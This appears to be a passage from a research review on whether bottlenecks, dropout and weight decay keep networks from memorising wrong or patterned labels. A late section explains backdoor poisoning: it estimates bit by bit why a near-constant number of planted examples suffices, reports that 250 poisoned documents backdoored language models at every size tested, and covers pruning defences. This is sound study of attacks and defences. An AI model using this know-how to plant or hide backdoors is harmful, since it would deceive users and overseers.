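Some papers report that bottlenecks reduce memorisation. In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) penalised networks for keeping information about the input beyond what they needed to predict the label. Fischer reports strong evidence that these networks do better on a group of failures that includes memorising random labels. In *Towards a Robust Differentiable Architecture Search under Label Noise* (2021), a six-layer network overfitted the wrong labels in a toy two-class problem with 20% of the training data corrupted. Adding noise inside the network, which the paper interprets as a variational bottleneck, reduced the overfitting.

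These results are compatible with the counterexample, because random noise in the representation can make it hard for an encoder to separate one mislabelled cat from the cats around it, whatever the penalty measures. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues cite a similar view from Amjad and Geiger, who attribute the benefits of such methods to the variational replacement for the original objective and to other training techniques, not to the original objective itself.

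Huang and colleagues tested the bottleneck directly on wrong labels in a December 2025 paper. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-34 reached 79.4% accuracy, while VIB with β = 0.01 stayed at chance, 10%. This collapse probably reflects the variational penalty more than the bottleneck principle, because the exact objective would favour keeping the class at that noise level for any β below about 0.27. In the paper's fuller comparison, VIB reached 72.6% at the same noise level.

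They also argue against cleaning the labels first and applying a bottleneck afterwards. Suppose a cleaning model f₁ produces new labels Y′, a bottleneck model f₂ learns from them, and a single model g cleans and compresses at once. If f₁ and g are equally good at cleaning, then

P(f₂ and g disagree) ≥ (H(Y′ | X) − 1) / log₂(c − 1),

where c is the number of classes. The inequality is weak support for their conclusion. A cleaning model that assigns one definite label to each image has H(Y′ | X) = 0, and the right-hand side is then negative.

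Their own method, LaT-IB, gives the network two encoders and one shared decoder. One encoder should capture the correct labels and the other the errors. Training has three phases:

1. **Warm-up.** The first encoder trains on all the given labels in the ordinary way, and it tends to learn the correct ones first.
2. **Knowledge injection.** The method sorts images into clean, noisy and uncertain sets. An image counts as clean if the network fits its label well and the two encoders give it similar codes, and as noisy if the opposite holds. The first encoder trains on the clean set, the second on the noisy set, and both on the uncertain set with predicted labels.
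3. **Robust training.** The method assigns each label mainly to whichever encoder fits it better. It also penalises the information that the two representations hold about the image and the information that they share once the label is known.

The table compares LaT-IB with plain VIB and with two methods that clean the labels before VIB training. ELR+ is a variant of ELR, and ProMix selects images whose labels are probably correct and mixes them to create more training data. Wei and colleagues collected the human labels. Symmetric noise draws replacement labels from all the classes, including the correct one, so a rate of 20% on CIFAR-10 means 18% of the labels are wrong.

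| Training labels | VIB | ELR+, then VIB | ProMix, then VIB | LaT-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 81.5% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 72.6% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 79.3% | 84.8% | 91.9% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 17% wrong | 83.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 40% wrong | 73.8% | 86.7% | 91.2% | 88.0% |
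| CIFAR-100, human labels, 40% wrong | 53.3% | 61.1% | 63.9% | 63.6% |
| Animal-10N, about 8% wrong | 76.3% | 85.9% | 85.5% | 88.5% |

Plain VIB did worst in every row. In the first row, which is closest to the running example, it was 13 points behind LaT-IB. LaT-IB did best at lower noise rates, but cleaning with ProMix did better in all four rows with heavy noise, despite the theorem. Huang and colleagues had shortened ProMix's training to save time, which slightly reduced its accuracy.

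The gains of LaT-IB probably come from its handling of labels rather than from compression. Like other methods for noisy labels, it selects images, replaces suspect labels with its own predictions and mixes training images. It was more accurate with less compression (lower β). Huang and colleagues also found that training VIB on labels cleaned by ELR+ often gave lower accuracy than ELR+ alone. Their two ablations remove whole training phases but keep the compression penalty, so neither measures what compression adds.

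The weakness also appears in data other than photographs. Huang and colleagues tested the graph information bottleneck (GIB), a version for networks of linked items, on collections of scientific papers linked by citations. Only 20 papers per class had training labels. On one collection, with 40% of these labels wrong, accuracy on the test papers fell from 69.5% to 55.1% between the 20th and the 100th pass through the data as GIB fitted the errors. On another, PubMed, LaT-IB reached 72.2% with 40% uniform noise, against 62.7% for GIB, a gap of 9.5 points compared with 3.4 points when the labels were correct.

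## Do dropout and weight decay prevent memorisation or delay it?

A network trained for a fixed time with dropout or weight decay often fits fewer wrong labels than one trained without them. These methods may prevent the network from memorising wrong labels, or they may only delay it. If they only delay it, stopping training earlier could give much the same benefit.

### Patterns first, errors later

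Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared how networks learn real and random data in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained a network on MNIST 100 times, each time from different starting weights and for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network got some images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random labels, or images of static, its success rate varied much less from image to image. Real data contain many easy examples because many images share the same patterns.

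Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, and fell as the network fitted the wrong ones. They also measured the share of validation images for which an unnoticeably small change would alter the prediction. That share rose steeply in the later stage, so fitting the errors took a more complicated function than fitting the real patterns.

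An engineer can therefore prevent a network from memorising many wrong labels by stopping training when accuracy on held-out images peaks. This requires no change to the network, so a constraint has to beat an unconstrained network stopped at its peak, not only one trained until it fits every label. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' test of the running example, an ordinary network stopped this way was 7.5 points less accurate than one trained on clean labels, which is roughly the most a constraint could recover.

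Early stopping constrains a model in much the same way as weight decay. In a linear model trained for a time t, gradient descent learns a share 1 − e^(−st) of the targets' component along a direction of strength s. Ridge regularisation with a penalty of 1/t learns a share s/(s + 1/t). At t = 1, the two shares are 98% and 80% for a strong direction (s = 4), and 9.5% and 9.1% for a weak one (s = 0.1). Both methods learn the strong directions first and mostly ignore the weak ones. According to the literature review in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Ali and colleagues proved that the errors of the two methods stay within a constant factor of each other for least-squares regression.

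Stopping early has drawbacks. Rare but correctly labelled images are also hard examples, so the network may not have learned them when training stops. The order of learning can also reverse, as Liu and Lu found when every training step used the whole dataset.

Large image networks may not need early stopping at all. Besides the experiment with randomly labelled automobiles, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* reports tests with random labels on the cats and dogs themselves. The larger networks again did best after fitting every random label.

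The paper offers a possible explanation using a model that it solves exactly. A kernel method learns a yes-or-no rule from labels, some of which are random. One part of the kernel learns the shared rule, and the other gives each training example some capacity of its own. The second part has strength b relative to the first. A fully trained model fits every label, but its predictions on new inputs use only a share s/(s + b) of what the labels contain along a direction of strength s. Ridge regularisation with a penalty of b would keep the same share, so the spare capacity acts like weight decay. If b is too small, test error rises late in training and early stopping helps. At the best value of b, test error at the end of training is the lowest that any kernel of this kind reaches at any stopping time. The paper does not establish how training would give a large image network a similar balance.

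### What regularisers did to random labels

Arpit and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with true labels and, separately, with random ones. They tried dropout, weight decay, and random noise on the inputs or hidden units, each at many strengths. A useful regulariser should make the random labels harder to fit without lowering validation accuracy on the real task. Dropout did this best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on images slightly altered to mislead it.

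One study concluded that regularisers, especially dropout, control the speed of memorisation. Its experiment does not show whether much longer training would have undone the benefit. It also does not show that dropout can separate right labels from wrong ones in a mixture, because the labels were either all true or all random.

Another result from Arpit and colleagues counts against the compression view. On MNIST, networks needed more hidden units to reach their best validation accuracy when part of the training set was noise. The same was true on CIFAR-10 when random noise replaced some of the images, which is one of the few findings on corrupted inputs. With random labels on CIFAR-10, network size made no clear difference. Arpit and colleagues suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data.

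### Memorising and rule-following units

In a network trained on photographs, it is hard to tell which parts hold the rule and which hold the memorised errors. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) uses a task where the two can be told apart. Its network adds two numbers, m and n, modulo 97. The network trained on half of the 9,409 possible problems, with 35% of the answers replaced at random. It had one hidden layer of 500 units, each of which squares its input.

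This task has a known exact solution in which every weight vector is a wave. A hidden unit reads m through one cosine wave and n through another of the same frequency, adds the two values and squares the sum. The square contains a wave in m + n. The unit's output weights form a matching wave over the candidate answers q, and multiplying the two gives

cos(2πk(m + n − q)/97),

where k is the unit's frequency, plus other terms whose phases vary from unit to unit. Over many units the other terms cancel, while the cosines add up to a peak at the correct answer.

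A unit that follows the rule should therefore have wave-shaped weights. Doshi and colleagues split each weight vector into its component frequencies and calculated the inverse participation ratio,

IPR = Σ aₖ⁴ / (Σ aₖ²)²,

where aₖ is the strength of frequency k. The ratio is 1 if a single frequency carries everything, ½ if two share it equally, and about 0.01 if all 97 do. Each unit's score is the average over its three weight vectors.

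Without regularisation, the network reproduced nearly all its training answers, including the wrong ones, and still solved nearly all the unseen problems. Its units formed two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores. When Doshi and colleagues removed units one at a time, starting with the lowest scores, the network reproduced steadily fewer of the wrong answers, but its accuracy on unseen problems and correct training answers stayed high. When they started with the highest scores, the network lost its ability to solve unseen problems but could still reproduce the wrong answers.

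Pruning by this score removes the errors and keeps the rule. In networks of 500 to 10,000 units, the number of units needed for the rule grew more slowly than the width, so wider networks could lose a larger share of their units and still keep the rule. But the score requires knowing the form of the solution in advance, and that form is unknown for tasks such as recognising cats.

The network's final state depended on the amount of data, the share of wrong answers and the regularisation. Doshi and colleagues distinguish six outcomes, which they call phases. The table gives the thresholds when 35% of the answers are wrong. In the two "inversion" phases, the network is more accurate on unseen problems than on its training set.

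| Phase | Accuracy on training answers | Accuracy on unseen problems | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | At least 90% | At least 90% | No regularisation |
| Partial inversion | 70% to 90% | At least 90% | Moderate weight decay |
| Full inversion | Below 70% | At least 90% | Strong weight decay or dropout |
| Memorisation | At least 90% | Below 90% | Too little data or too many wrong answers |
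| Forgetting | Below 90% | Below 90% | Very strong weight decay, after the network has learned the rule |
| Confusion | Below 90% | Below 90% | Very strong dropout; the network never learns the rule |

### Three regularisers, two mechanisms

Weight decay turned memorising units into rule-following ones. As it increased, the units' scores rose. At full inversion, almost no low-scoring units remained, and the network gave the true answer even to training problems labelled with wrong answers.

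The order of events shows that regularisation did more than delay memorisation. Networks on this task can memorise their training set long before they solve unseen problems, a pattern called grokking. With regularisation, the network first reached high accuracy on both the training set and unseen problems. Its training accuracy then dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%, the share of training examples with correct answers, as it unlearned the errors. Stopping at the first peak in test accuracy would have kept errors that further training removed.

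A likely reason is that weight decay keeps shrinking every weight, so only weights that the gradient keeps renewing last. Thousands of examples support a wave that encodes the rule, but only a few support the weights that store a particular error. At the setting that produced full inversion, the optimiser in its usual form shrinks each weight by 15% per step. With slightly stronger weight decay, even the waves collapse, which is the forgetting phase.

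Dropout also left the network with rule-following units, but for a different reason. The exact solution needs only 49 frequencies, so a layer of 500 units can have about ten units for each. If dropout switches some off, others with the same frequency still carry the signal, whereas a memorised answer has no such duplicates. Very strong dropout makes the network effectively narrow, and it then learns neither the rule nor the errors.

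A batch normalisation layer rescales each unit's output using the current batch of examples and a learned multiplier. Here the memorising units remained, but their multipliers were small, so they had little effect on the answer. Part of the benefit came from training in small batches, which reduced memorisation on its own.

Weight decay was more reliable than dropout in other settings. Three-layer networks with ReLU units and small transformers, the type of network behind language models, reached full inversion only with weight decay. Dropout rates above 10% did not help the transformers. On MNIST with wrong labels, weight decay again led a four-layer network to full inversion, while stronger dropout lowered accuracy on both training and test images. However, with the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, weight decay worked only within a narrow range on the arithmetic task. This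 may partly explain why tuned weight decay failed to stop memorisation in Harutyunyan and colleagues' MNIST test with 80% wrong labels.

### Why noisier labels call for more dropout

*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) offers a theory of how dropout limits the damage from noisy labels. A fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs, and random noise of variance σ² is added to each numerical label. A "student" network with one hidden layer learns from these examples. During training, each unit is active at any step with probability r. At test time, all units are active and their outputs are multiplied by r. When the inputs have very many dimensions, a small set of equations predicts the whole course of training, and simulations closely matched these predictions.

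In the simplest case the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. Each student unit's weights have a part that points in the teacher's direction and a random part picked up from noise. Without dropout, both units learn from the same noisy examples at every step, so their random parts are nearly the same and add up. When dropout keeps each unit active with probability r = 0.68, both units are active in only 46% of the steps, so their random parts differ more and partly cancel in the output. Early in training, the correlation between the random parts equals r.

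Dropout has a cost, because each unit also trains on fewer examples and aligns less well with the teacher. Early in training, the change in test error is proportional to

η(1/3 + σ²)(r³ + r⁴) − r²,

where η is the learning rate. The last term is the gain from learning the teacher's rule. In the other term, r³ comes from each unit's own random part and r⁴ from what the two random parts have in common. More label noise increases the weight on that term, so the best r falls. For η = 1, the formula gives a best dropout rate (1 − r) of about 9% without label noise, 51% at σ² = 0.5 and 66% at σ² = 1.

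Adjusting the learning rate could have the same effect at this stage, and if it is tuned together with r, the best choice is no dropout. Later in training, too much dropout can prevent the student's units from specialising in different parts of the teacher's rule. Strong dropout is therefore a poor choice at low noise, but at high noise a less specialised network with more dropout can still have lower error.

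Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the best way to vary dropout during training. The best schedule uses no dropout while the student is aligning quickly with the teacher, then gradually increases it. With noisier labels, the phase without dropout is shorter and the increase is steeper.

Both papers leave out memorisation, because the student sees each example only once. The noise disturbs the weights, but the student has no chance to fit an example's particular error. The theory therefore explains why dropout averages out noise, but not whether it stops a network from storing 10,000 wrong labels over hundreds of passes. Mori and Mignacco suggest studying repeated examples in future work.

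### Dropout at test time

In *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, Goel and Chen (2021) trained networks on the same wrong labels repeatedly. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on when the network classifies new images, runs each image through several times and combines the results. They compared networks using this method with the same networks without dropout on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 35% wrong labels, and on Animal-10N, whose errors come from human annotators.

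Monte Carlo dropout gave higher accuracy on held-out images in all three cases. On MNIST, the two networks had similar accuracy on the noisy training labels after 100 passes, but the one with dropout was much more accurate on clean images. This suggests that the network with dropout had fitted about as many wrong labels, but that those labels affected its other predictions less.

Dropout also raised the share of units that barely responded to any test image, from 9% to 51% in the first fully connected layer of the MNIST network. Goel and Chen attribute the robustness to this sparsity, arguing that it leaves fewer free parameters to fit the errors. But they measured the units' activity, not the number of weights, and one layer of the CIFAR-10 network had fewer of these unresponsive units with dropout than without. They also did not test ordinary dropout, which is off at test time, so the gain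 could come from dropout during training, from averaging several predictions, or from both.

### Finding the rule in a network that has memorised

If the rule survives in a network that has fitted every error, it may be possible to recover it without preventing memorisation. Liu and Lu did this by filtering the weights of a network trained on modular addition with 80% wrong answers. Replacing a trained network's ReLU units with squaring units also kept or improved its accuracy on unseen problems, and made it reproduce fewer wrong answers. However, dividing the units into a memorising group and a rule-following group worked less well than filtering, because the rule was spread across units that also stored errors. The clean split that Doshi and colleagues found therefore does not hold for every network, even on the same task.

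Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the rule in image networks. They trained the networks on shuffled labels without dropout or early stopping, usually until the networks fitted nearly all the labels. Then they took one layer's outputs for all the training images with a given label and calculated the main directions in which those outputs vary. They assigned each new image to the class whose directions lay closest to the image's output at that layer.

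With one exception, this method classified clean test images much better from at least one layer of each network than the network itself did. At one noise level, it more than doubled the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Averaging may explain much of the gain. In the running example, about four fifths of the images labelled "cat" are cats, so the directions these images share mostly describe cats. The method is not a substitute for good training, because the networks had low accuracy to begin with and the best layer varied. But the result shows that part of the damage is in how the later layers use the representation, which still holds much of the rule.

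Memorisation also changes the gradients during training. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) calculated each training image's gradient in the last layer and measured the effective rank of these gradients, which is 10 if they spread evenly over ten directions. Correctly labelled images tend to push the weights in a few shared directions, whereas wrong labels add directions of their own, so the effective rank rose while the network was memorising. It collapsed once the network had fitted the errors. The peak was about 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% wrong labels.

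At the peak, between 69% and 96% of the 100 images that contributed most to the rise had wrong labels, depending on the network and dataset. With the human labelling errors that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, the figure was 94%. In several settings the rise began before test accuracy fell, so an engineer could in principle use it to decide when to stop training. But Bathula and Joshi identified its start only after training had finished, and they present it as a diagnostic rather than a training method.

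Language models show a related pattern. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) examines curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Each memorised passage has its own sharply curved directions, which look flat when averaged over many examples because they differ from passage to passage. The directions that support general abilities stay moderately curved across examples. Memorisation here means reciting training text, which is usually correct, so the finding concerns storage in general, not resistance to errors.

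### Prevention depends on the strength of the constraint

Weight decay affects the final network as well as the speed of training. If it is strong enough, the network will not retain memorised errors however long it trains. Doshi and colleagues achieved this with weight decay, and Achille and Soatto did so with a penalty on the information in the weights. Ordinary strengths of weight decay are often too weak to do this in image networks, including the regularised network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels.

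The form of weight decay also affects memorisation. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) compares ordinary weight decay with a version that pushes weight matrices towards low rank. On MNIST with 60% wrong labels, the low-rank version was almost 18 percentage points more accurate and memorised fewer of the wrong labels. These figures come from the end of training, when the network with ordinary weight decay has had the most time to overfit, so the advantage over early stopping may be smaller.

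The evidence that dropout prevents memorisation is weaker than the evidence for weight decay. Dropout produced full inversion in the two-layer arithmetic network, but did worse than weight decay in deeper networks and on MNIST. Arpit and colleagues found mainly that it slowed memorisation. An experimenter can distinguish prevention from delay by training well past the point where clean accuracy peaks and tracking accuracy on the wrong labels separately. If that accuracy keeps climbing, the constraint is only delaying memorisation, and the results need to be compared with those of an unconstrained network stopped early.

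## What happens when the errors follow a pattern?

Most experiments on compression and wrong labels use random errors, which are the easiest case for a constraint. A constraint keeps random errors out because they take many bits to describe, not because they are false. An error that follows a short rule takes almost no bits to store, so a constrained model can learn it as readily as a correct pattern.

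### The price of a consistent error

Suppose someone relabels every cat in the CIFAR-10 training set as a dog. A description of this change needs only the original class and its new label. There are 10 × 9 = 90 such pairs, so the description takes log₂ 90 ≈ 6.5 bits, however many cats there are. If a random 30% of the cats are relabeled as dogs instead, the description must also identify which ones. That takes H(0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits for every cat in the set, or about 4,400 bits for 5,000 cats.

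The consistent change creates 5,000 wrong labels and the random one only 1,500, yet the random one needs a description almost 700 times as long. A constraint may even make a model more likely to learn the consistent error, because a classifier that doesn't separate cats from dogs is simpler than one that does. That classifier cannot score above 90% on clean test images.

Many real errors fall between these extremes because they depend on a visible feature. Suppose the 1,500 relabelled cats are exactly the black ones. A model can then replace 4,400 bits of exceptions with a rule about black cats, which shortens the total description if the rule takes fewer than 4,400 bits. A constraint tight enough to exclude this rule would also exclude a correct rule of the same length that saved as many bits. More data makes the problem worse, because the saving grows with the number of cats but the length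 of the rule does not.

What counts as a short rule depends on the network. Li, Zhang and Xu (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, propose that a network resists wrong labels better when its architecture suits the true rule more than it suits the errors. They support this with theory and with experiments in several domains. Errors that follow a pattern, unlike random ones, may suit some architectures.

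### When the majority is still right

A model can learn the pattern of the errors without losing accuracy. For example, it may learn that 30% of cats are labelled "dog" and still answer "cat", because "cat" remains the most common label. Accuracy falls when a wrong label becomes the most common one for some recognisable kind of image.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculate where this happens. If a share ε of each class is mislabelled and the errors spread evenly over s wrong classes, the true label keeps a share 1 − ε and each wrong label receives ε/s. The two are equal at

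ε = s/(s + 1).

With ten classes and symmetric noise, s is 9 and the tipping point is 90%. With pair noise, s is 1 and the tipping point is 50%, however many classes there are.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several methods for handling noisy labels. The table shows clean test accuracy for one of them, CleanLab, which removes images whose labels look wrong before training a ResNet-32.

| Wrong classes per true class | Tipping point | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
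|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88.4% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 83% | 88.9% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 50.7% |

Accuracy collapses near the predicted points. At 80% pair noise it falls below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network has learned to predict the wrong labels.

Patterned errors can do harm well before the tipping point, because a model sees only a limited number of similar examples. For example, suppose the classifier that takes a vote among the 15 nearest images is given an image whose neighbors are all cats. With 40% symmetric noise, "cat" fails to win the vote less than 1% of the time. With 40% pair noise, it fails about 21% of the time, even though most cat images are still labeled correctly.

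The overall error rate can also be misleading. In the black cat example, only 3% of all training labels are wrong, but every black cat is mislabeled. Oyen and colleagues tested the general case on small synthetic datasets by changing the labels of the points farthest from any class boundary. Accuracy fell significantly when only 10% of the labels were wrong. In their analysis, the worst errors create a new boundary in a region where the true class was clear.

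### Mistakes that annotators share

Human labelling errors partly follow a pattern. Wei and colleagues had three workers label each CIFAR-10 image, and each worker was wrong about 18% of the time. If the errors had been independent and symmetric, a majority vote with ties broken at random would have been wrong for about 6% of the images. The actual figure was 9%, so the workers tended to make the same mistakes on the same images. In CIFAR-100, the most common label was wrong for some classes, including pine trees, shrews and streetcars. No method that relies on the majority can recover those classes from the labels alone.

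Wei and colleagues also generated artificial errors that matched the human rates of confusion between classes but did not depend on the individual image. An ordinary ResNet-34 was 4.5 to 6 percentage points less accurate after training on one worker's labels than on the matching artificial ones. When they kept a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, 40% of the labels were wrong, and the gap grew to 9 points. The network also became confident in the human errors more readily than in the artificial ones. On CIFAR-100 the gap in accuracy was only 1.2 points. On CIFAR-10, ELR, which favours a network's own early predictions, did slightly better with the human errors than with the artificial ones.

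Real noise is not always harder to learn from than artificial noise. In *NoisywikiHow* (2023), a text classification benchmark with real labelling errors, a model generalised much better under real errors than under artificial ones at the same rate. If real errors fall mainly on ambiguous examples, they may shift the boundary between two classes only slightly, whereas artificial errors also affect clear examples. This would fit the analysis by Oyen and colleagues, but it doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result.

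Few experiments have tested compression on such errors. In one, Xue and colleagues used a mislabelled version of Stanford Cars and found that intermediate density did best. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) describe building that version in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*. They searched for images by class name, had three to five people check whether each label was correct, and replaced a chosen share of the original photographs with wrongly labelled ones. The wrong images resembled correct ones but came from outside the dataset's 196 car classes, so training on them was unlikely to make a network mistake one of these classes for another. This makes them a mild form of patterned error.

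In a preliminary test by Huang and colleagues, a variational bottleneck did not help against patterned errors. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, it reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for an ordinary ResNet-34.

### True and false rules in language models

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training filters out random errors but not consistent ones. The main training text contained 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, while in another all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed a single false rule.

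Krestnikov measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which inflates the score because random errors divide their probability among many forms. A model with 86 million weights scored 87.4% on the usual test and 59.0% on Krestnikov's measure.

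The same model's preference for the correct solution over one that followed a consistent false rule was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the two solutions were equally long. It therefore modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors, but not to consistent ones. In a version of the experiment with encyclopedia text, models also showed no preference for the true paragraphs when a fixed substitution replaced every "France" with "Japan" and changed other names in the same way.

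The result was the same for larger models. In another version, a digit visible in the problem determined which of about ten possible wrong answers appeared. The table gives the share for the correct solution on new problems.

| How the wrong answer arises | 474 million weights | 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| From a choice that one visible digit determines | 43.4% | 43.7% |

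The correct answer's share in the last row fell below 50% because the models also spread probability over other wrong answers. Compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected, the correct answer still held 65.1% at 474 million weights, so the row does not mean that the models preferred the false answer. Krestnikov could not tell whether they had moved towards the false system or had become less sure of the arithmetic.

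Krestnikov had argued that models filter a false rule more strongly the longer its description, but withdrew the claim after testing it. The test used a wrong multiplication rule that added an offset from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. The correct share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so it did not rise with the length of the table. The 55.6% is also an exception to the main finding, because a single consistent wrong rule did worse than the correct one, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. Whether the model could predict the wrong answer from the problem mattered more than the length of the rule.

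This result is only weak evidence against counting bits. A table of 64 offsets takes at most a few hundred bits, which is small when it accounts for more than a thousand wrong answers, while random errors take several bits each. The experiment may have varied the length of the rule too little to show an effect, and predictable errors also take fewer bits to store. Krestnikov treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they measured.

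The experiments also don't support the idea that smaller models filter errors better. In the main test, models with 3.5 to 26 million weights gave the correct solution less than 50% probability, even when the errors were random. Part of this shortfall comes from the measure, because small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred in training.

When the errors were consistent, models favored the more frequent solution, as the majority argument predicts. When consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones 60 to 40, models preferred the false one in 72% of comparisons, and at 80 to 20 they preferred it in 90%. With four random wrong solutions for every correct one, the largest model in the main test still gave the correct solution 36.1%, compared with the 20% that copying frequencies would give.

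### Shortcuts

A training set can also mislead a model when every label is correct. Photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so a model can learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. This shortcut fails on a waterbird photographed on land.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict when a network will rely on a shortcut. With N training examples, the cost of relying on a given clue is

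bits to describe the model + N × excess bits per label.

The excess is the extra length needed to encode the labels when a model predicts them less well than the best possible model. A simple clue has a short description but a high excess. As N grows, the excess dominates, and a longer but more accurate description gives the smallest total length.

The test used a variant of MNIST where the task was to judge whether a digit was below or above 5. The digit's shape was the reliable clue. Its colour was a simpler clue, but it matched the label only in some settings. Each image could also carry one of many small watermarks, which were highly informative during training but useless elsewhere and required a lot of memorising. The table uses invented numbers to show how the three clues compete.

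| Clue | Description | Excess per label | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 bits | 0.4 bits | Below about 16,000 |
| Shape | 5,000 bits | 0.1 bits | Between 16,000 and 450,000 |
| Shape and watermark | 50,000 bits | 0 bits | Above 450,000 |

More data first makes the model more reliable, by ruling out the colour, and later less reliable, by making the watermarks worth learning. Marty and colleagues tested each switch separately. To estimate description length, they measured how much data a network needed before it could use a clue well. The switching points they predicted had a correlation of 0.976 with those of trained networks. However, the trained networks moved gradually from one clue to the next, whereas the theory predicts a jump. The theory also assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of clues, which is seldom true in real tasks.

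Marty and colleagues varied the amount of data, but their formula also implies what a compression constraint would do. Giving description length ten times the weight has the same effect on the choice of clue as dividing the data by ten. The boundaries in the table would move to about 163,000 and 4.5 million examples. With 50,000 examples, an unconstrained model would use the shape and the constrained one would use the colour. With a million examples, the unconstrained model would learn the watermarks and the constrained one would still use the shape. Compression can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the misleading clue is more or less complex than the reliable one. Compressed language models did worse on HANS, a test designed so that superficial clues fail, which fits the case where the misleading clue is simpler.

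Some training settings produce compressible models that also resist shortcuts. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on datasets where a simple clue matched the label for most training images but not in testing. In one dataset, each CIFAR-10 class usually came with its own kind of image damage, and only 10% of training images broke the pattern. Few studies test patterned damage to the inputs. Higher learning rates made networks rely more on the object itself and keep more of their accuracy after whole units were pruned. The effect appeared across several architectures and optimisers.

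Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit to the images that break the pattern. With a large learning rate, a network that follows the shortcut makes confident mistakes on these images, and the mistakes appear to play an important part in correcting it. Training with a large learning rate produces compressibility and resistance to shortcuts together, so the finding does not imply that compressing an ordinarily trained network would give the same protection.

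### Planted examples and model size

Some attackers plant training examples that make a model behave normally unless the input contains a particular marker, in which case it gives an answer the attacker chose. This is called a backdoor. A single short rule, "this marker means that answer", covers every planted example, and it conflicts with almost nothing else in the data because the marker rarely appears elsewhere. A model can learn the rule without losing any accuracy on clean test data, so clean test accuracy cannot reveal the backdoor.

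Counting bits suggests that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data, because adding clean data does not make the rule less useful for compression. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 bits to describe. Among 50,000 labelled images, listing a few dozen planted ones as separate exceptions takes about 14 bits each, so the rule becomes the shorter description after about 70 examples. Among 50 million images, each exception takes about 25 bits because there are more images to pick it out from, and the rule becomes shorter after about 40.

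Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar independence in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that linked a marker to gibberish. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, although the planted text made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's. 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

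Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the number of planted documents still determined the outcome. Tests with a different backdoor in a 6.9-billion-weight model gave the same result, as did fine-tuning an existing model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the planted examples had been mixed in.

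Smaller models were therefore no safer within this range. Souly and colleagues compared full models of different sizes and did not prune any model or restrict what it could store. Their finding is consistent with the argument from bits, but they did not test that explanation.

### Pruning as a defence

Pruning has a longer history as a defence against backdoors in image networks. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the idea that a backdoor may use units that stay inactive on ordinary images. The method runs clean images through the network, removes the units that respond least and then trains the remaining network further on clean data. In some cases it cut the attack's success rate to zero, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

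They also found that neither pruning nor further training alone was enough against a sophisticated attacker. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) chose units differently, removing those most sensitive to small, deliberately harmful changes. They reported success with as little as 1% of the clean training data.

Unlike the compression constraints in the rest of the evidence, both methods use trusted clean data, which show what behaviour is wanted, to decide what to remove. Deleting the smallest weights or random ones, as the experiments on label noise did, gives no reason to expect that the backdoor will be removed first.

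## Does limiting the update protect fine-tuned language models?

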